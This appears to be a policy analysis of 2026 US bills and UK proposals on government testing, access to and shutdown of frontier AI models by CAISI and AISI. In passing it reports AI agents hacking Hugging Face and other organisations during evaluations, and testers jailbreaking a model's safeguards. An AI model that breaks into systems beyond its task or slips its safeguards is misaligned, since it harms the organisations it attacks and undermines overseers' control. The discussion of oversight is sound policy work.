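Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm before it reaches a customer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. A law that applied only to public releases would not cover such an incident.

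The draft would also let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. No other proposal contains this power. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That would be a major change for a centre that could not publish its own test results in 2026. CAISI would need people at each leading laboratory who could understand its research, and a defensible way to measure how fast capabilities grow.

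The draft would give the Commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The delay is understandable because CAISI would have much to build, but developers could release several generations of models before the standards applied. During that time, the government could halt a model but would have no general right to test it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which appeared in the same week as the SAFE AI draft, would create a licensing system in which IVOs assess advanced models and developers cannot release one without approval. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he explained his reasons in October, arguing that companies which put safety first risk falling behind, so voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. This is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't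 settle whether they should require approval of every release.

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison fits Anthropic's two models in June better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which needed no licence. Formal approval would at least put the decision on a statutory basis. At present a developer can launch a model before an evaluator has finished testing it, but under licensing the developer would have to wait. The public would then blame officials for approving a dangerous model, and the company would blame them for holding up a safe one.

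### Agencies that could displace CAISI

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would have the NSA conduct mandatory reviews under Commerce Department rules. Their September bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would give NIST the more conventional task of developing guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

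The NSA has secure facilities, skilled hackers and a role in the June order, so it is a natural choice for testing cyber capabilities. It has less claim to expertise in biology or in measuring a model's tendency to deceive its developers. People outside government would probably also find its results harder to check.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and require any developer above a computing threshold to submit its models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

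The AI Kill Switch Act competes with CAISI over emergency powers more than over testing. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. WLRN reports that developers of advanced systems would have to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users. The Department of Homeland Security would have the power to order a shutdown. Hashim and Irwin, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026), reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The department would still depend on testing or monitoring by others to learn in time that a model needed to be stopped.

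Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, would keep the standards work at NIST. Her 7 October framework, which is not a bill, calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that independent auditors would have to verify that a developer had met federal safeguards before it could release a covered model. That comes close to a release requirement, although the auditors would do the verifying.

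### The proposals compared

The table shows the proposals as they stood in early December 2026. A dash marks a point that public accounts leave open.

| Proposal | Who tests | Developers covered | Is submission compulsory? | Who can block | Time limits | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI, with private assessors | A handful of frontier laboratories | Yes | Nobody on the strength of a test | – | National rules would build on state laws |
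| Anthropic draft | Developers and registered outside evaluators | Very large models, plus over $500m AI revenue or $1bn AI research a year | Yes, to outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Overrides some state AI laws |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Mainly frontier developers with over $500m yearly revenue | To IVOs; not to CAISI | CAISI has no such duty; it refers violations | 15 days to report incidents; CAISI section lapses after 3 years | Displaces laws on model development for 3 years |
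| FRONTIER Act (July text, November changes) | IVOs licensed by an under secretary | IVO duty above $5bn revenue and $10bn AI spending in 36 months | To IVOs | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | IVO report every 6 months; incidents in 72 hours | November version displaces only weaker laws |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Frontier developers | Yes | Commerce secretary | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months | States may go further |
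| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Developers of advanced models | Yes, for approval | Government, by withholding approval | – | Stronger state laws survive |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce rules | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing role | Developers of advanced systems | No; they must maintain shutdown methods | Homeland Security | – | – |

These plans would impose quite different compulsory duties. Under FRONTIER, a company must let a private assessor that it has hired examine it, and the assessor may focus more on the company's practices than on any one model. Under the SAFE AI draft, government staff would test the model itself. A developer could therefore comply fully with FRONTIER without ever letting a federal employee prompt its models.

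### A developer that refuses

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a new model in three weeks and declines to let outside testers use it. The company believes its own tests are enough and fears that the testers would leak its methods.

Under the July text of FRONTIER, the company would already have an IVO. If it refused timely access, it would break the law and risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general, or that of a state that had opted in to the scheme, could sue for the penalty and an injunction ordering the company to comply. The IVO would record the refusal in its report, and the under secretary could demand an extra assessment.

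None of this would automatically delay the launch. Three weeks of refusal might cost the company $21 million, while its revenue averages about $55 million a day. An injunction would be a more serious threat, if the government could obtain one in time. The secretary could issue an emergency order only on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a refusal alone doesn't prove such a risk. If the department had published relevant testing methods, the secretary would also have to apply them before making a final finding, which is hard to do without access to the model. The secretary might instead be able to issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary basis.

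Under the SAFE AI draft, once its main provisions took effect, the company could withhold the model only by keeping it from government evaluators already working on its premises. The evaluators would probably know about the model well before the planned launch, because models would also be tested before internal use. The company would face civil penalties, and the secretary could block the release. For the first 18 months after enactment, however, the testing duty would mostly not yet apply. The secretary could use the emergency power during that time but, much as under FRONTIER, would have to show a danger without a test.

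MONITOR would put the burden on the company. It would need an assessment to get approval, and approval to release the model lawfully, so officials would not need to prove anything. If the approval rule covers only release, the company might still use the model internally while it argued its case. That exception would matter more as companies gave AI a larger part of their own research.

A dishonest developer might do better to cooperate partially than to refuse outright. It could offer an older or weaker version of the model it intends to launch. FRONTIER guards against this with penalties for misleading reports and a duty on IVOs to report when new capabilities invalidate an earlier assessment. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to notice a switch because they could follow a model through its development.

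### Preemption

Congress can displace state law on a subject it regulates. Hendrix explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that the June draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States would have kept their general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and their authority over models after deployment.

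Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the California laws this would reach included one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", meaning that federal rules would have governed their subject instead.

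Supporters wanted companies to face one set of rules. FRONTIER followed in July. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic co-sponsors, praised its uniform standards in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte and contrasted them with a patchwork of fifty states. This concern is real because a company that trains one model for the whole country cannot easily build a different version for each state.

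Several groups objected to the June draft, including Public Citizen, which campaigns for consumers, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), thought the draft was the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The timing of the federal rules matters because a state law already in force offers some protection, while the draft gave large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks.

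The politics then shifted quickly, and in December none of the three leading bills would preempt stronger state laws, a shift Hashim and colleagues called remarkable. By contrast, Anthropic's draft would still override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. OpenAI had come to support what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common safeguards and Congress later adopts them.

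A federal minimum protects people in states with no AI law, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want, because they would have to meet both the federal rules and those of the strictest state. Courts might also struggle to decide which law is stronger. For example, a state could require faster incident reports than FRONTIER but weaker audits, and a judge would then have to compare the laws provision by provision.

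### Whether one body should lead

Companies would find it simpler to deal with a single federal body. A developer preparing a launch might otherwise have to satisfy the NSA on cyberattacks, the Energy Department on weapons and CAISI on everything else, each with its own security rules. Each extra handover of an unreleased model also adds to the risk of theft. But several agencies can share one entry point, as they already do through CAISI's TRAINS taskforce.

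A single body could also pool the few people who can run a good evaluation. AISI needed five months to prepare its Zero Energy range, and three American agencies building similar ranges would compete for the same staff. Some duplication is useful, though, because different teams find different faults. If AISI routinely spots vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss, according to Transformer, a government that relied on one team would not learn about the vulnerabilities that team overlooked.

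If Congress passed several of these bills, agencies could issue conflicting orders. The Commerce Department could approve a model under MONITOR and Homeland Security could order it shut down the next day. This is a reason to give one agency the power to stop a model, though that agency need not do all the testing. Anthropic's draft avoids the conflict by barring every agency except Commerce from acting, but that would leave no federal alternative if Commerce failed to act on a serious warning.

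Critics of a lead role for CAISI can point to the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. CAISI is part of a department that promotes American business, and it has depended on developers' goodwill for access. Compulsory testing would reduce that dependence but would not protect CAISI from political pressure, which did more visible damage in 2026. Embedded evaluators would also find it harder to stay independent, because they would work alongside the people they were meant to judge. Rotating them regularly between companies would help.

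The events of 2026 also show the danger of relying on one institution. The White House removed the person chosen to lead CAISI after four days, and the centre stopped publishing its research. If CAISI were the only body allowed to test, an administration could weaken all federal oversight by weakening CAISI. FRONTIER would partly address this by giving the IVOs' reports to state attorneys general who opt in, so federal officials could not keep a bad result to themselves.

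A more specific weakness is that CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. Putting the NSA in charge would solve this for cyberattacks but not for biology. Congress could instead keep CAISI in charge and require other agencies to supply cleared experts. That would work only if those agencies had to answer CAISI's requests within a fixed time, since they have their own priorities.

The most radical alternative is to use private auditors. In a statement supporting FRONTIER carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, argued that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Such verifiers could pay higher salaries than the government and would not lose a director because the White House changed its mind.

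A competitive market needs customers, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories. An IVO that lost one of them could lose much of its income, so it has a reason to be lenient. The institute suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent with so few laboratories. To limit the problem, the July text of FRONTIER includes conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on the market. An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe.

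However, the bill would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection. But the immunity weakens Freedman's claim about accountability, because an IVO that carelessly missed a fatal danger would risk little more than its licence. Some evidence on the supply of auditors may come soon, because the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

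The case for making CAISI the place where developers submit their models and other agencies contribute expertise is therefore stronger than the case for making it the only tester. CAISI does not need the power to stop a model, but its findings should go to whoever has that power, and the law should require that person to respond to them in writing.

### What the November elections change

Democrats will take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. FRONTIER, the codification bills and the other bills already introduced will lapse then. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December, but by early December there was no sign of either.

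The new majorities make it easier to pass a strong bill through the House, but two obstacles remain. The first is the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote. Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that this is probably achievable, partly because Republican senators such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action on AI.

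President Trump could then veto the bill. He has rejected calls for regulation and called warnings that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the figures above, that would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a bill strong enough to be useful could attract that many Republicans at present levels of concern.

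Smaller measures have better prospects. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and kill switches might win two-thirds support. Sponsors could also attach provisions to a must-pass bill, which the president would find harder to veto. Most of these measures could pass without giving CAISI any new role. Congress might then create a shutdown power before deciding who should test the models, roughly the order in which the SAFE AI draft's provisions would take effect.

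Democrats also have to agree among themselves. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Semafor reported in November that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. This dispute matters for CAISI because the Science Committee oversees NIST, while the Energy and Commerce Committee has FRONTIER, and committee leaders tend to favour agencies they oversee. In the Senate, Cantwell's framework would fit well with a strong NIST, but Schiff has his own bill, and the two would have to reconcile her audits with his licensing.

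Republican support will matter even in a Democratic Congress. In early December, SAFE AI was the only one of the three leading bills with a formal Republican sponsor, and Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about rejoining her bill, the revised FRONTIER Act. His sponsorship would probably bring some of the Republican votes the bill needs, though he might ask for stronger preemption in return.

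## The British debate over a statutory institute

In the United States, members of Congress have led the effort to write CAISI into law. British ministers promised in the first months of Keir Starmer's Labour government to do the same for AISI and to set binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026, under a second Labour prime minister, the government had not introduced a bill to do either.

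### How the promise was made and put off

The debate began with doubts about voluntary access. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, argued in its post *Safety first?* that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. The group wanted new statutory powers to replace voluntary access. Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Commons science committee were concerned that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit.

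Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, repeated the aim but did not list a bill. In November Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

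In its reply to the science committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for developers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, with the aim of "strengthening its voluntary collaboration role with AI developers".

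Ministers were therefore offering to make AISI permanent in law without giving it powers over companies. Campaigners have sometimes interpreted the promise more broadly. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, cites a similar commitment to support its proposal to make AISI a regulator.

The government does not appear to have published the consultation. By June 2025 ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, the subject of a long dispute between the Commons and the Lords over another bill. That broader bill has not appeared either. The current session of Parliament opened in May 2026, and Mondaq, which publishes briefings by law firms, found no progress on an AI bill after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July. No minister seems to have formally withdrawn the promise about AISI.

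### Proposals in Parliament, September 2026

The government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. Pressure for such a bill was already growing, partly because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

Some members of the House of Lords tried to add emergency shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before them. The bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations it covers would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to add what he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". According to Mondaq (2026), the Lords amendments would let a secretary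 of state order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system as a last resort, on grounds including a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life.

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the department's statement that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is true, but it does not fully answer the amendment, which Clement-Jones intended for emergencies. An order to a British data centre could stop an agent running there, even if a foreign company had built the model, though it would not stop a copy running abroad. The government has a majority in the Commons, so it could remove the amendment if the Lords passed it.

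Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a much more ambitious bill that month. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. It defines these as systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or get round the human authorities in charge. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that might be used to build them.

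Published accounts of the bill give the powers to the government and mention none for AISI, though someone would have to measure whether a model was approaching that level of capability, and AISI would be an obvious choice. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support. The Commons had scheduled its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. There is no sign that the bill advanced that day.

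On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. Such a regulator would have a much wider remit than AISI, which concentrates on the most capable models. None of the September proposals is known to give AISI any legal power. The Lords amendments would put the secretary of state in charge, and ministers mentioned AISI mainly as part of the scientific work they preferred to new powers.

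### Narayan's speech and the response

On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, who had asked about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He added that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, but had published an article in the Times.

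Narayan gave a fuller account in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he praised AISI as one.

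The comparison also supports his critics. The Factory Act of 1833 gave its inspectors a legal right to enter mills without the owners' consent. AISI has over a hundred experts by Narayan's count, far more than the inspectorate had at first, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets it.

In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo, who leads UK public policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that the announcements included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration, and Polo added that it might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

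Her last point follows from the scope of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which regulates organisations whose services the public depends on. A hospital could have to report an attack by an AI agent while the agent's developer had no duty to report anything. A rule for developers would need a new category of regulated company and would have to cover near misses inside a laboratory, which might not involve an essential service.

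Press accounts differed on how firm the plans were. Infosecurity Magazine reported that amendments to the bill would address loss of control, while Tech.eu wrote that the government was exploring ways to strengthen the bill. Later events fit Tech.eu's account better. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* described one planned amendment, which would commit the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. It did not mention an amendment on loss of control or near misses.

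The government was more definite about funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an extra £120 million for AISI in the October budget, which is nearly two years' funding if press estimates of its present budget are right. The money will allow AISI to do more testing, but it does not oblige developers to submit anything for testing. A later government could also reverse the increase more easily than it could repeal an act.

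### The business committee's report and Burnham's guardrails

On 18 November Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed parliamentary proposal so far. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Among other things, the UK has no statutory access to models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a release. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, called AISI's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

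The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. That session may not start until late 2027, the earliest Mondaq expects the next King's Speech. Ministers could introduce a bill sooner, since new bills can be added during the current session. Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so a response should come by about mid-January 2027.

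Burnham set out his position on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He proposed four principles: humans must keep control of AI, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how companies manage them, and AI should do good. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records him saying that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Burnham didn't say who would employ them or whether a company could refuse them.

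He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation that Britain would lead during its G20 presidency in 2027. He also read out two passages from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. In them, AISI warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. AISI did not ask for new legal powers in either passage.

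Downing Street announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said that he had asked companies to be transparent and was offering AISI's help with independent evaluation. Ministers' aims were now much closer to those of Byrne's committee than they had been in September. The announcement did not change developers' legal obligations, and they could still decline AISI's help.

### A research body in statute

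The most modest reform would establish AISI by act of Parliament as a research body and leave its access to models voluntary. This is close to what Starmer's ministers promised. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a proposal from the Tony Blair Institute, recommends an independent, technical, arm's-length body with no regulatory role. It would develop the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety tools, and support outside assessments of models and developers' practices.

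An act to make AISI a statutory body would have to establish it as a legal entity separate from its department, list its functions, and specify who appoints and dismisses its leaders. It should also set out how far ministers can direct AISI's work and whether AISI can publish findings without their consent. A recent precedent is the 2022 act that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. That act made the agency a corporation and barred ministers from dissolving it during its first ten years.

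Such an act would bind ministers and AISI, but not developers. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be as free to decline a test as a company in San Francisco.

Burnham's reorganisation of government gives some support to the argument that a statute would make AISI more durable. In July, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described how the new prime minister had scattered responsibility for technology policy across departments. In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that parts of the abolished technology department had still not been reassigned. A statutory AISI would have kept its functions, leaders and legal identity whatever happened to its department.

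Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office at once, however, so it was not among the parts left without a department. He has since raised its profile and funding. The reorganisation was disruptive, but it does not show that AISI has faced political hostility as CAISI has. A statute would mainly protect AISI against a future government with different priorities.

Greater independence might also reduce AISI's influence. Its staff now work in the prime minister's department and can brief him directly, as the November letter shows. An arm's-length body could still do this, but ministers might treat it as one outside adviser among several. An act could reduce that risk by giving AISI the right to send urgent findings to the prime minister and requiring a reply.

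### A power to require access

Parliament could go further and let AISI, or another public body, require developers to provide models and information. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued for such statutory powers since 2024, and Byrne's committee lists the lack of them as one of the ten gaps it identifies. A body with only these powers could test a model without the developer's consent but could not stop its release.

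The act would need to define which developers and models it covered, and when the duty began. A duty that began only at public release would miss dangerous internal use, which Byrne's committee wants safeguards to cover. The act would also have to define "access", because a company could otherwise comply by offering an ordinary customer account. Earlier evaluations showed that testers may need a large computing budget and a version of the model without safeguards. The act would also have to protect trade secrets, punish refusal and allow developers to appeal against unreasonable demands.

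The committee also wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. That would cover updates released under an old name, but only if the act said what counts as material, because developers change their models often and AISI could not retest every small revision.

It would be hard to decide which companies the law reaches. Google DeepMind, for example, has staff and offices in London, so Parliament can easily impose duties on its British company. But that company is owned by Alphabet, which is American, and the weights of a Gemini model may sit on servers abroad, controlled by another company in the group. The British company might respond to a demand for the model by saying it had no authority to hand it over.

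British courts do not readily assume that a power to demand information extends to foreign companies. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not use a general power of this kind to make KBR, an American engineering company, produce documents it held abroad. KBR had British subsidiaries but did no business in Britain itself, and Parliament had not clearly extended the power to such cases.

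An act on access to models would therefore need explicit wording. It could place the duty on the whole corporate group, or on any company that offers a covered model to British users. Parliament took the second approach in the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to foreign internet services with a significant number of users in the UK.

With similar wording, an act could cover OpenAI and Anthropic as well as DeepMind. Byrne's committee writes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach". This understates what Parliament can legislate for, but it is a fair description of what British officials could enforce. Officials could fine a company's British business or seek a court order against it, but they could not seize model weights in California. The US government might also forbid the company to comply, having blocked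 foreign testers' access earlier in the autumn.

The power would be most useful against a developer with a substantial presence in Britain and no conflicting order from its own government. It would be much less useful against a Chinese laboratory that published its weights online and had no British office. AISI could download and test that laboratory's model without permission, but only after release.

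### A regulator that can stop a release

The strongest proposals would let a public authority delay, restrict or prohibit a model. Their supporters disagree about whether AISI should be that authority.

ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. Its plan would put the regulator under the science department, which no longer exists. A May 2025 petition to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), similarly asked for AISI to evaluate models before release and block those that posed a threat. It argued that legal powers would protect AISI's impartiality and help it last. The petition had 15 signatures when the site recorded it, too few to show public demand.

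Byrne's committee wants a separate regulator. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the powers the committee recommends. The regulator could make developers submit their safety claims to outside checks, halt dangerous training or tests, hold back or ban a release, and shut down services whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would supply technical evidence.

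The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a similar division in July. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm. It credited AISI with world-class technical ability but found it "disconnected from regulatory action". In August, Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that people who think AISI provides enough protection misunderstand its job, because it can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot require it to.

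An act to create this regulator would need everything in an access law and much more. Parliament would have to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, or tell ministers how to set them. It would also have to decide how much evidence the regulator needed before stopping a model, how quickly a developer could appeal, and whether the ban stayed in force during the appeal. The Tony Blair Institute recommends leaving technical details such as thresholds and evaluation metrics out of the main act, so that officials can update them. This makes sense for measurements that soon go out of date, but Parliament should be more reluctant to delegate the decision about how much danger the public must accept.

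The regulator could order any company to stop offering a model to users in Britain. An American developer could comply by leaving the British market and still sell the model elsewhere. British users would be safer from misuse within the country, but an attacker abroad could still use the model against a British hospital. If a model has open weights, a ban after release could at most restrict the companies that host it, because people would already have copies.

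A British regulator with power over training could inspect research at DeepMind's London offices and order it to stop, but it would have little practical control over training in California. Google, the company with the largest stake in British research, could then face the tightest British supervision, which would give it a reason to move sensitive work to the United States. Rules based on where a developer sells its models would avoid much of this problem, but they would apply too late to prevent an accident during training.

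### Trust, investment and the separation of testing from enforcement

The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator because that would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body, and developers might then cooperate less.

The Tony Blair Institute earlier argued that research and regulation needed an unusually close link because regulating AI would remain a research problem. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes its proposal for a national laboratory, Sentinel, that would become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. This is compatible with the institute's later proposal if the laboratory advises a regulator without becoming one. The later proposal puts more weight on the risk that companies may stop trusting a tester with enforcement powers, and the earlier one on the risk that a regulator without technical knowledge may make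 bad decisions.

British practice supports both arrangements. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates air crashes, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Keeping the two apart encourages people to speak openly to investigators, who do not apportion blame. But the investigators also have legal powers to obtain evidence. The trust argument is therefore much weaker against a power to require access than against a power to punish or ban.

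By contrast, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency both assesses medicines and decides whether companies may sell them. Drug companies still submit their data because they cannot sell without approval. A regulator can get cooperation this way if it controls a market that companies want to enter, but Britain is a small part of the world market for AI. OpenAI or Anthropic might decide that an early launch in the United States mattered more than a British licence.

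The risk to investment is harder to judge. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that resilience should not involve "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Byrne's committee argues instead that businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it and that Britain could export its expertise in testing. Neither offers evidence of how a particular British law would affect developers' decisions. An act that only made AISI permanent would cost developers nothing, so the effect would probably depend more on what the law required than on AISI's legal status.

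A clear law might also give companies predictability, as it would in the United States. The committee argues that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, but a vague statute would leave this unclear.

On balance, Byrne's committee has the better case for separating AISI from the regulator, provided that the law connects them. The law could give AISI a right to obtain models and a duty to send serious findings to the regulator, which would have to respond by a deadline and explain any decision not to act. Developers would probably be somewhat less candid, knowing that a bad result could have consequences. But AISI would not decide the penalty, and it would have less reason to shape a scientific finding around the decision it wanted.

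The regulator would still need technical staff of its own to question AISI's findings and judge a company's reply. It would have to recruit them from the small group of specialists that AISI and the developers already compete for. If it relied entirely on AISI, then AISI would in practice decide whether a model could be released, despite the formal separation between the two bodies.

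## Access across the border and the meaning of parity

American companies build most of the models that a British access law would cover. AISI has so far gained access to those models by cooperating with its American counterpart and relying on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026 it failed to get access to at least one major model this way.

### The 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes in early April 2024. AISI describes it as an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts. When the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, it planned to work closely with AISI to give the companies feedback.

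The institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI before their release. They published their findings in November and December 2024, within a month of each launch. Each institute ran its own tests, mostly on the same subjects, and compared the new models with earlier ones.

The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The American team gave it 40 publicly available cyber challenges. It solved 13 of them (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model (35%). Sonnet did better than the comparison models on AISI's own apprentice-level challenges. The testers also got round its built-in safeguards in most cases, using public jailbreaks.

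The o1 tests did not cover safeguards. The model solved 45% of the 40 American challenges, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved, while the next best model solved 35%. o1 had no such lead on AISI's challenges, and in most other areas the institutes found it roughly level with existing models. They called their findings preliminary because they had tested for only a limited time.

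A model's ranking therefore depended partly on which institute set the questions. That is a good reason to have two testers, as long as they share enough about their methods to explain why their rankings differ.

### What the governments have promised since

The institutes do not appear to have published another joint report of this kind, but they have continued to test some of the same products separately. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. AISI had looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

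The governments made a new commitment that month in the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum signed during President Trump's state visit to Britain. Under it, CAISI and AISI were to work towards best practice in measuring models, improve understanding of the most advanced capabilities, and exchange staff. The passage on the institutes did not repeat the 2024 promise to share access to models. In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended talks on carrying out the deal because of trade disputes, and it is unclear how much of the deal has survived.

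Neither memorandum is binding. British governments use memoranda of understanding when they do not want to create legal obligations. A treaty would have had to go before Parliament and would normally have needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. The developers were not parties to either memorandum, so when AISI did not receive a model, it had nothing it could enforce against the US government or a company. The British government nonetheless told reporters in September 2026 that AISI "continues to work closely with the US government", according to Business Standard.

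### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

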